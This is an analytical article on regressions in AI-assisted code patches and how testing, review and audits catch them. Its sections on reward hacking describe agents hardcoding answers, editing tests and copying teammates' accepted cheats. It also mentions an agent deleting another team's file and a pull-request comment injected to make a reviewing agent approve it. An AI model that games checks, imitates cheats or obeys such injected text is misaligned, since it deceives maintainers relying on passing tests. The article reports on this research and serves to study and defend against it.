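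The change came as AI was writing more of the fixes. A November test version of Linux 7.4 contained many AI-assisted ones, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). Automated review is growing too, and Posch notes that one group of kernel developers runs several models on each patch to weed out invented problems. Still, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who quit because low-quality AI patches were taking up too much time.

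Nobody seems to have published a regression rate for AI-assisted kernel patches. Researchers could estimate one by counting how many commits with an "Assisted-by" tag are later named in a "Fixes:" tag. They could then compare that share with the share for similar commits from the same months without an "Assisted-by" tag. Some of those commits would also be AI-assisted, so the comparison would probably understate any difference.

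## Testing what a patch can break

Unlike Sashiko, which looks for regressions by reading a patch, regression testing reruns the existing tests on the patched program. Reviewers don't have to spend time until a previously passing test fails.

Big test suites are slow, and an agent may try several versions of a fix. It can save time by running only the tests for its own task, but then it misses damage in other parts of the program.

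SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, takes a similar shortcut. It runs an AI patch against only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue themselves. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on benchmark-passing patches from three AI tools. On average, 7.8% of those patches failed.

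### How TDAD picks the tests

Regression test selection means running only the tests that a change could affect. Projects usually do this on a server after the author submits the change. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that does it earlier, so that an agent can fix what it broke before anyone else sees the patch.

Suppose the invoicing program has three functions, each in its own file and with one test:

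| Function | Purpose | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_amount` | Turns typed text into a number | "1,250" gives 1250 |
| `invoice_total` | Calls `read_amount` on each line of an invoice and adds up the results | A French invoice for "12,50" and "7,50" comes to 20 |
| `format_address` | Prints a customer's address | The postcode is on the last line |

An agent fixes the Ohio shop's bug by deleting every comma. It runs the test for `read_amount`, which passes, and submits the patch. The French invoice now comes to 2,000 euros, and the agent didn't run the test that would have shown this.

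TDAD prepares for this by analysing the code. It records which functions call each other, which files import each other and, partly from file names, which tests belong to which code. It then writes a text file that lists the tests connected to each source file. After editing `read_amount`, the agent searches the list and finds two tests, one for `read_amount` and one for `invoice_total`. It runs these and skips the address test. The `invoice_total` test fails, so the agent revises the patch.

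In a real program the list could be very long, so TDAD scores each test and by default keeps at most 50. The score is 0.7 times a weight for the type of connection plus 0.3 times a measure of confidence in it. A test that directly exercises the changed code has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, so it scores 0.97. A test that reaches the code through other functions has a weight of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.56, so it scores 0.66. TDAD can miss connections, because which function a Python program calls may not be determined until the program is running.

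### What the 70% reduction counts

Alonso and colleagues tested TDAD on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model whose weights anybody can download, compressed to fit on consumer hardware. They compared TDAD with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that told the agent to write tests first but included no map.

| | Ordinary prompt | Tests first, no map | TDAD |
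| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Previously passing tests that failed | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The 70% reduction that the paper reports is the fall from 6.08% to 1.82%. These percentages are based on the number of broken tests, so a patch that breaks 300 tests counts 300 times as much as a patch that breaks one. The share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall, and was 30% with the ordinary prompt and about a third with TDAD.

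Alonso and colleagues prefer to count tests because that measures how much damage a patch does. This is reasonable, but the result then depends on very few patches. Two tasks from the astronomy library Astropy account for 402 of the 562 failures under the ordinary prompt. In one, the ordinary patch broke all 322 tests and the TDAD patch broke 12. In the other, the ordinary patch broke all 80 tests, while the agent with TDAD submitted no patch. Without these two tasks, the rates are 1.8% for the ordinary prompt and 1.7% for TDAD.

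TDAD is meant to help prevent disasters, so leaving out the two worst cases is unfair to it. But a patch that breaks every test often contains a basic mistake, such as a syntax error that stops the program from loading. An agent can discover that by running any test, without a map.

The benchmark also can't measure much of what TDAD is meant to do. It counts failures only in the test files that the human fix changed, so it leaves out most of the damage elsewhere in the code that a map of the whole program might prevent.

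A second trial used 25 tasks, a different agent and a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It found no regressions with or without TDAD, so it neither supports nor contradicts the reduction. The agent resolved eight tasks with TDAD and six without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why writing tests first may have backfired

Alonso and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise to 9.94%. The long instructions may have crowded out code that the model needed, because a small model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The agent also attempted more ambitious fixes in more files, without information about which tests those files could affect.

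The first explanation has some support. When an automated process cut TDAD's own instructions from 107 lines to 20, the share of tasks resolved rose from 12% to 50% on a very small set. However, this is little evidence about regressions, because it measures only whether tasks were resolved.

Chance is another possible explanation. Four patches broke every test and account for 683 of the 799 failures. Without them, the rate is 1.6%. On two of those four tasks, the agent with the ordinary prompt had submitted no patch, so it could not have broken anything.

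Writing a new test first also does little to protect existing behaviour, so the agent still has to run the old tests. Alonso and colleagues didn't test larger models, and they acknowledge that the instructions may not make those models perform worse.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

An agent that runs every test can still miss faults in behaviour the tests don't cover, as with the Spring AI patches that blocked only the known attack.

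Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for faults that the developers' tests had missed. It compares an AI patch with the human fix for the same issue. It identifies functions that the patches change, or that call the changed code, and uses a language model to write new tests for them. It keeps a test if one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found such a difference for 29.6% of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark.

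A difference doesn't prove that the AI patch is wrong, since a bug may have several acceptable fixes. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. The three AI tools are now old, so newer agents may do better.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic simplification turned off, creating any point in SymPy gave an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The AI patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever simplification was off. Ordinary points then worked, and the patch passed the benchmark's tests, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it had correctly rejected before. The human fix repaired the check instead.

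Human reviewers are stricter than the benchmark too. Alonso and colleagues cite a review by the evaluation group METR in which maintainers of three Python projects examined 296 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half, with regressions and poor code quality among the main reasons.

More tests would help, and agents now write more of them. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that 31% of agents' pull requests added or changed a test file in January 2025, rising to 52% in July. Over the whole period, the share for bug fixes ranged from 27% for Cursor to 46% for Copilot, so most fixes came without a new or updated test. Haque and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the tests.

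Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that a generated test can be based on the same misunderstanding as the patch. An agent that always treats commas as thousands separators might write a test requiring "12,50" to give 1250. The test would pass and make the regression look intentional to the next programmer. Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests an agent saw while working and which the evaluators held back until the end.

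### Regressions over months of maintenance

Most benchmarks give an agent one task and then stop. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had agents keep working on the same program. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects and cover, on average, 233 days and 71 commits of real development each.

In each round, one agent examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. There are at most 20 rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's code, so an early shortcut can cause problems in later rounds.

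Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, managed it in more than half.

The risk from any single change is lower than that suggests. If a task takes all 20 rounds and each round carries the same independent risk, a 25% chance of finishing without a regression corresponds to a risk of about 6.7% per round, and a 50% chance corresponds to about 3.4%. Tasks that ended sooner would imply a higher risk per round. The measure also counts regressions that the agent later repaired, and Chen and colleagues had no human developers do the same work for comparison.

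Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to show a general trend. Each company's newer models always scored higher overall than its older ones, and the figures date from March 2026, so current models probably cause fewer regressions.

Even this test may overstate agents' ability, because every task begins with code that people wrote. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared later agents' results on code that developers had changed and code that agents had changed. It concludes that starting from developers' code overstates how well agents can maintain a program once they have to work on their own code.

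### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent could also make the test for the Ohio bug pass by adding the line `if text == "1,250": return 1250`, but "1,300" would still give 1.3. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the work it is supposed to measure.

How often agents cheat varies widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists Gray Swan's rates for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

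These are not rates for bug fixes. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and it deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, had an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too big to be explained by this imprecision, so a company's choice of model could greatly affect how far it can trust a passing test.

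The instructions matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% did the same. A project that merges one hardcoded answer might get more of them from agents that read its code, though Vaid's agents saw a shared record of submissions rather than an ordinary repository.

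In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that made it easy to hardcode answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at detecting this in clear cases. Hidden tests, which an agent can't hardcode answers to because it hasn't seen them, added very little to what the model could detect. A simple precaution is to run the old tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, and to have a person approve any change to them.

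### Comparing the old program with the new one

PatchDiff needs a correct fix for comparison, which a project doesn't have when it is fixing a bug for the first time. A tool can instead compare the patched program with the old one, without anyone specifying the correct results beforehand. It generates thousands of inputs, runs both versions on each, and lists every case in which the results differ.

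In the SymPy case, the list would have shown that, with simplification off, the patch made SymPy accept ordinary points, as intended, but also imaginary ones. A reviewer who saw the imaginary points would probably have realised that something was wrong. In the invoicing program, the list would include "12,50" changing from 12.5 to 1250.

A reviewer still has to decide which differences the author intended. This is easiest for refactoring, which shouldn't change the results, so any difference is worth checking. A bug fix should change some results, but if it changes thousands, the reviewer may stop before checking them all.

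The comparison can't find an incomplete fix. If "1,250,000" gives 1.25 both before and after the patch, it won't appear on the list.

### Releasing to a few users first

Some regressions appear only when real customers use the program. A company can limit the harm by giving a new version to a small group first, while its servers monitor crashes, errors and unusual results. If these exceed a set level, the servers automatically restore the old version. Otherwise, the company extends the release in stages until everyone has it.

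In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows customers without trying it on a small group first. Withdrawing the update after 78 minutes prevented further damage, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages.

A small first group can miss a rare fault. Suppose the invoicing company has 10,000 shops as customers and picks 100 at random for the first group. If 3% of the shops write amounts the French way, the group has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a regression affects only one shop in a thousand, the chance of including an affected shop is about 10%.

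The servers also have to detect the fault. They will detect a crash within minutes, but they will miss an incorrect invoice for 1,250 euros unless they compare it with the shop's earlier ones. The regressions in Li and Paxson's sample often went unrepaired for weeks, so a trial of a day or two would probably miss many like them.

A staged release also delays urgent security fixes for most customers, and it is unlikely to reveal that such a fix is incomplete.

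## Two proposals: end human review, or audit understanding

Tests and staged releases miss many regressions, so most projects still want a person to read each patch before merging it. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that projects should drop this requirement for most changes and let AI agents do the checking. Bodkin and colleagues would instead make people show an independent auditor that they understand the work agents do for them, and stop that work if they can't.

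### The argument for dropping human review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, offers no new data but draws on earlier studies to support three claims.

The first claim is that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost. Those goals are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus argues that people are bad at finding defects, citing a 2015 Microsoft paper which concluded that reviews there didn't find deep logic errors. Agents look much stronger, since the best resolve more than 80% of the tasks in the SWE-bench benchmark. An agent can also consider the whole file, the tests and every function's history at once, while a human reviewer usually reads only the changed lines. Agents can spread knowledge by explaining any piece of code on request. The paper gives no separate argument about the team's awareness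 of changes.

SWE-bench measures how well agents write patches, not how well they judge patches written by others. Sashiko's test is more relevant, and it detected 53.6% of the kernel bugs there, but the test left out the bugs that people catch. Monperrus lists a direct comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research, and concedes that until someone does it, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence.

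The second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Monperrus argues that people can't spot subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so they approve whatever looks right, and that the number of reviewers doesn't grow with the amount of code. The point about reviewer numbers is well supported, for example by the company where pull requests tripled and review shifted towards AI. The point about people approving whatever looks right is less certain. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers sent back a larger share of changes after agents arrived, which they wouldn't do if they were approving everything. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the median project merged almost nothing without review in any month, whether the author was an agent or a person.

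The third claim is that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on it, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. Agents also leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. But Monperrus doesn't estimate how many defects people would still catch, or how much harm those defects would do.

Whether human review is worthwhile depends heavily on how many hours it takes and how many regressions people catch that agents would miss. A team of 20 that spends 10% of a 40-hour week on review uses about 350 hours a month. If people catch one such regression a month, that's 350 hours per regression, which is too much for a misaligned button but could be worthwhile for a bug that bills customers a hundred times too much. If they catch ten, it's 35 hours each. The abstract of the paper's June version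 lists only the first two claims.

The proposal is less radical than its title, because Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, and agents would ask for help when unsure. However, the paper counts bug fixes and refactoring as routine changes that agents can approve alone. A fix that looks routine can still do serious damage, as the Linux patch of a few lines did when it made the kernel refuse most valid network names. A person or an agent would have to recognise such a risk before deciding that a patch needs no human review.

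### Faster reviews, with no count of missed bugs

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined what happened when projects brought in AI reviewers, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods: before generative AI reviewers, with language models that only commented, and from the first agent reviewer onward.

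They measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, this figure fell from 8.5 days before AI to 6.0 in the agent period. In projects that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. In a third group, which had relied heavily on the earlier language models, it did not change significantly.

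This measure makes large changes look fast. A 100-line change that takes one day scores 10 days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change that takes three days scores 3. Pull requests with agent reviewers were more likely to be large in the two groups that sped up and less likely in the third, so some of the improvement may come from size. But agent-started reviews in those two groups were also less likely to last more than two days, so part of the improvement is probably real.

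Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they didn't count bugs. They counted six warning signs, known as review smells:

- The decision takes more than two days.
- The same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests.
- The change is longer than 500 lines.
- The reviewers ask for changes more than three times.
- The description is empty or lacks context.
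- Nobody but the author takes part.

After AI reviewers arrived, 69% to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one of these signs, while the rate was 78% to 94% for most kinds of review that involved AI or other bots. Most of the gap came from the second sign, the repeated reviewer, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews, 53% of those with agents and 60% of those with the earlier models. A project that runs one AI tool on every pull request shows this sign automatically. Relying on one reviewer for everything carries a risk, but the result doesn't mean that AI reviewers miss more bugs than people.

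The study also gives some support to Monperrus's complaint about careless approval. In most reviews led by agents, the agent posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project merged the fix, even though someone who can't reproduce a bug can't tell whether a patch has fixed it.

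*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) is more negative about AI reviewers. It examines pull requests in the AIDev dataset that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from review tools, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. In 60% of a set of 98 rejected pull requests with comments only from tools, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem such as a crash or a security flaw.

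Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that these tools should assist people rather than replace them. That may be right, but a merge rate is weak evidence for it, since a good reviewer lowers the merge rate of bad patches. Tool-only pull requests were also twice as likely to still be open (20% compared with 10%), which suggests that no maintainer had looked at many of them. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't measure noise in the merged pull requests, so we can't tell whether noise contributed to the rejections. The most common tool in the rejected group was GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general reviewer.

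Many companies already use both agents and people to review code. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 47% said agents reviewed their own code, and 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, benefits if companies worry about agents checking their own work. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones, and 22% said their organization tracked the defects that reached users. Without tracking those defects, a company can't tell whether it could safely drop human review.

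### When author and reviewer share a blind spot

Monperrus would replace the human reviewer with an independent agent, but two agents that run the same model may not be independent. Suppose an agent patches the invoicing program to delete every comma from amounts because it assumes they are all in the American format. A second copy of the model has the same training, so it may well make the same assumption and approve the patch. A human reviewer who grew up in France probably wouldn't, because the French write decimals with a comma.

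Adding reviewers helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose agents write 100 faulty patches and each of two reviewers misses 20 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 that the first missed, and four get through. If the second reviewer misses 15 of the same 20, then 15 get through. In both cases, each reviewer catches 80% when tested alone, so a company can't discover the problem by testing them one at a time.

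Models catch many of their own faults when asked to look. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that the researchers had mathematically proved to be vulnerable, and recognised the problem in 70 of them (78.7%). The test included no safe code, though, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

It's harder to measure how much a different model would help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested Gemini, GPT and Claude models as reviewers of 30 pieces of code, all written by a single Claude model. With only one author, a reviewer that does well may have different blind spots from the author's or may be better at reviewing in general. Separating the two explanations would require at least two models that each review their own code and the other's.

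Monperrus recognises the problem and suggests requiring several different models to agree before a merge. This should catch more faults, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public code and may share some blind spots. Requiring agreement also creates false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 10% of sound patches, together they will block 27% of them, and somebody then has to sort those out. The paper lists whether agents can reliably review one another's code as an open question, which is a large gap in its argument for letting them do it.

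Agents also have a weakness that human reviewers don't. An attacker can put a comment in a pull request that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus says there is no complete defence against this.

### One accepted cheat can lead to many

Faults can also be linked because agents learn from each other's work. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The instructions forbade code that got around the test and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. When their teammates' shared record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat.

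Good review didn't fully prevent this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. Such a strict reviewer would presumably stop most of these copies, so the main problem would be extra work. A weaker reviewer would let more of them through.

Reversing a decision later only partly helped. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if nobody had ruled on the cheat yet (20% of agents cheated), but 82% still cheated if the system had already accepted it. If real projects work the same way, it's much better to catch a bad patch before merging than to revert it afterwards.

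These rates are probably far higher than in ordinary bug fixing, because cheating was the only way to pass. They also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking a sample of agents' work to see whether the people responsible for it understand it. They don't expect people to read everything that agents write. They designed these comprehension audits for companies that use AI to build more advanced AI, and consider ordinary software a promising area for later research.

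An audit programme has six stages:

1. Independent auditors learn the company's systems and methods.
2. They follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases, and watch for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. They choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because they look important or risky.
4. They study each contribution and then question the people responsible for it, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.
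5. The company appeals the result or fixes any gaps in understanding.
6. The auditors report on trends and improve the process.

A contribution is a meaningful piece of work, such as a new component or a completed experiment, and may include hundreds of commits. Contributors learn about the audit only after the auditors have prepared, and the meeting follows soon after to leave them little time to cram. They can use AI to find a file but not to answer a question. Somebody in the room must be able to explain each important aspect of the contribution, but no one person has to know everything.

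The required depth depends on the subject:

| Tier | What it covers | What contributors must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions | Thorough answers, including about edge cases and failures |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Good general knowledge and evidence of care |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does internally | No more than experts in the field generally know |

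Contributors can pass, pass on condition that they fix a minor gap, or fail. A single critical gap means they fail. The company must then pause work on the contribution, and any release that depends on it, until the team shows that it understands the contribution. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its permission to release software and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, because punishment would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

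In an invented example, a team has built a program that ranks AI models after test runs and promotes the best one. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, the tests pass, and people have reviewed every pull request. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team leader says the program excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

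The question that exposed the fault would also be a good one to ask in an ordinary code review, but a reviewer can approve a change without asking anything. In an audit, the author has to answer the question without help.

### Fewer comments for each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI to show that human attention is falling. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code per quarter by the end.

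| Type of pull request | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Signs of AI use | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| From 42 very prolific accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The comment rates cover only merged pull requests that a person reviewed. Reviewers were about as likely as before to look at an ordinary pull request, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. The prolific accounts merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter and probably relied on automation. The share of their pull requests that got reviewed fell much less in projects that were active throughout the study, where it was still 44% in June 2026.

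The fall in comments per line overstates the change in what reviewers did. Pull requests without signs of AI use got longer, and comments on each one fell by only about a quarter. The line counts also include generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers have little reason to read closely. Some review may also have moved outside pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes tools in which developers review code while talking to an agent, which leaves no record in a pull request.

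Even so, a comment now has to cover more than twice as much code. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that understanding has declined. In their invented example, the usual measures looked healthy even though the team didn't understand its own program.

### What an audit costs and what it can find

Bodkin and colleagues haven't tried the method. They propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits. They expect it to take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting preparation such as training the auditors. That's around 45 auditor hours per audit, enough time for 90 half-hour code reviews. Suitable auditors would be hard to find, because they need as much expertise as the people they question.

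The number of audits a company needs to detect failures depends on how common they are. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance, a company needs nine audits if a quarter of its contributions would fail, 22 if a tenth would, and 45 if a twentieth would. If only one in a hundred would fail, it needs about 230, or more than 10,000 auditor hours at the pilot's rate. Audits are therefore much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than a few badly understood changes.

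A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One failure in 22 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Deliberately auditing risky contributions would find more failures for the same money, but the results wouldn't represent the company as a whole.

With so few audits, most faulty patches would never come up in one. If audits reduce regressions, it will be mainly because people who might face one check their work more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and trusted automation less. That makes the effect plausible, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be among programmers who supervise agents.

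### Does understanding prevent regressions?

Nobody has tested whether teams that pass a comprehension audit cause fewer regressions. One reason to expect it is that Yin and colleagues traced incorrect fixes to developers new to the files. Both proposals cite a study that linked more thorough review to fewer defects after release. Bodkin and colleagues take it as support for human review, but Monperrus points out that disciplined teams may both review more and write better code. The same objection applies to audits, since a careful team would probably pass more of them and cause fewer regressions anyway.

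A team can also understand its code and still be wrong. In a second invented example, an engineer dismisses a strange test result for poor reasons but can explain what happened and admits the weakness when questioned. The team passes because the audit measures understanding, not judgment. A team that can't explain its patch might fail even if the patch works perfectly.

The pilot wouldn't settle the question, because its planned measures include gaps in understanding, agreement between auditors and time spent, but not regressions. Counting later fixes to the 22 audited contributions wouldn't be enough either, since at a 10% failure rate only about two would have failed. A company could instead audit a random selection of its teams and compare how many regressions their work and the other teams' work cause over the following year. It could test Monperrus's proposal similarly, by letting agents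 alone approve a random selection of low-risk fixes and counting the regressions that reach users.

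## Estimating regressions at scale

Nobody has counted the regressions that reach users under each kind of review, but three quantities are enough for a rough estimate:

escaped regressions per month = patches submitted × share faulty × (1 − catch rate)

A faulty patch here is one that contains a regression. The last factor is the share of faulty patches that tests and reviewers miss.

Suppose a company's developers submit 1,000 patches a month, 10% of them contain a regression, and review and testing catch half of those. Then 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50 regressions escape each month. Now suppose the company starts using agents, the number of patches rises to 3,000 a month, and review and testing catch only 30% of the faulty ones because reviewers are busier. Even if the agents' patches are no worse than people's, 3,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 210 regressions escape each month.

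Tripling the number of patches would, on its own, have raised the number of faulty patches that reviewers miss from 50 to 150. Raising the share they miss from 50% to 70% would, on its own, have raised it only to 70, so volume matters more in this example.

### Which quantity matters most

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result, so each factor's importance depends on how much it is likely to change. The number of patches has no upper limit, and agents' pull requests on GitHub rose about sixfold in six months. Judging by merged code, the share of faulty patches has changed much less, with agents' changes having about 1.6 times the odds of needing a repair.

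How much the missed share can grow depends on how good review was to begin with. The table uses 1,000 patches a month, 10% of them faulty.

| Catch rate | Regressions that escape | Increase if all review and testing stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |

A fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90% doubles the number of regressions that escape review, while a fall from 50% to 45% increases it by only 10%. Tired reviewers therefore cause the largest proportional increase in projects that review carefully. In a project that has always caught few regressions, the volume of patches will nearly always matter more than a drop in the catch rate.

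To keep escapes at 50 a month with 3,000 patches, the company would have to catch 83% of the faulty ones. It could also keep catching half if better agents cut the share of faulty patches from 10% to 3.3%. That would be a big but not implausible improvement, given how quickly the agents' laboratory scores have risen.

The formula assumes that reviewers accept or reject every patch. A faulty patch that sits unread for months has neither escaped nor been caught, so the formula overstates escapes in a project with a growing review queue.

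### An estimate from merged changes

No study has measured all three quantities in the same place. Starting from merged changes is easier, because a fault rate measured after merging already includes the effect of review. Multiplying that rate by the number of merges gives the number of faults that review missed, without needing a catch rate.

*Who Finishes the Job?* found that 2.34% of people's merges and 3.68% of agents' merges had at least one verified fix within 30 days. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If 310 agent merges replaced 100 human ones, the number needing a fix would rise from about 2.3 to about 11.4, which is 4.9 times as many. If agents' merges needed fixes only as often as people's, the number would be about 7.3.

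The uncertainty in the rates matters more than the details of how the researchers counted:

| Rates used | Repaired merges per 100 by people | Repaired merges per 310 by agents | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rate for both | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 times |
| As measured | 2.3 | 11.4 | 4.9 times |
| Corrected for mislabelled fixes | 2.1 | 10.4 | 4.9 times |
| Adding merges observed for under 30 days | 2.6 | 14.0 | 5.4 times |
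| Low end of the agents' odds (1.10 times people's) | 2.3 | 8.0 | 3.4 times |
| High end of the agents' odds (2.39 times people's) | 2.3 | 16.8 | 7.2 times |

In every row, the increase in the number of patches multiplies expected repairs by 3.1, a larger effect than that of worse patch quality, which multiplies them by at most 2.3.

These numbers combine the volume of pull requests at one company with fault rates from popular open-source projects, which is an imperfect match. The factor of 3.1 is for pull requests that developers opened. The share merged fell from 91% to 85%, so merges grew by a factor of about 2.9. People also wrote roughly a tenth of the changes. Correcting for both lowers the estimate from 11.4 to about 10.3.

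The larger problem is that the company may have had different fault rates. Its revert data support the lower figure of 7.3, since reverts didn't grow as a share of pull requests. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. If faulty merges had grown in step with reverts, the figure would be only about 5.6. That is probably too low, because reverts lag behind merges and miss many faults. The company's data can't rule out 11.4 either.

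The ratios are more useful than the totals, because not all verified fixes repair regressions and the study missed repairs made after 30 days. Using the ratios still requires assuming that agents' and people's merges have a similar mix of faults and similar delays before repair.

### Why 53.9% doesn't belong in this calculation

The 53.9% failure rate that 1Password reported is far too high for ordinary merged pull requests. Applied to 310 merges, it would give 167 bad ones. The rate describes unreviewed candidate patches for six difficult vulnerabilities, and some of those patches were written from deliberately wrong instructions. Ordinary merged pull requests have passed whatever checks the project uses, and most involve easier work.

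A rate for candidate patches could go into the first formula, where the catch rate accounts for review. But 53.9% would be the wrong rate for counting regressions there too, because it mostly reflects patches that failed to fix the flaw and excludes fixes that wrongly changed other behaviour. The regression rate in that test was about 25%, and it applies only to vulnerabilities as hard as those six.

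### How many regressions are still hidden

Users have to live with more regressions than escape in any one month, because each stays in the program until somebody finds it. The number still hidden is roughly:

undiscovered regressions = regressions escaping per month × average months to discovery

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. It applies to anything that arrives, stays for a while and leaves. If 20 customers an hour walk into a café and stay half an hour on average, about 10 are inside at any time.

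If 50 regressions escape each month and people take an average of three months to discover one, about 150 are hidden at any time. If 210 escape each month, about 630 are hidden. To get back to 150, the company would have to discover regressions in about three weeks on average.

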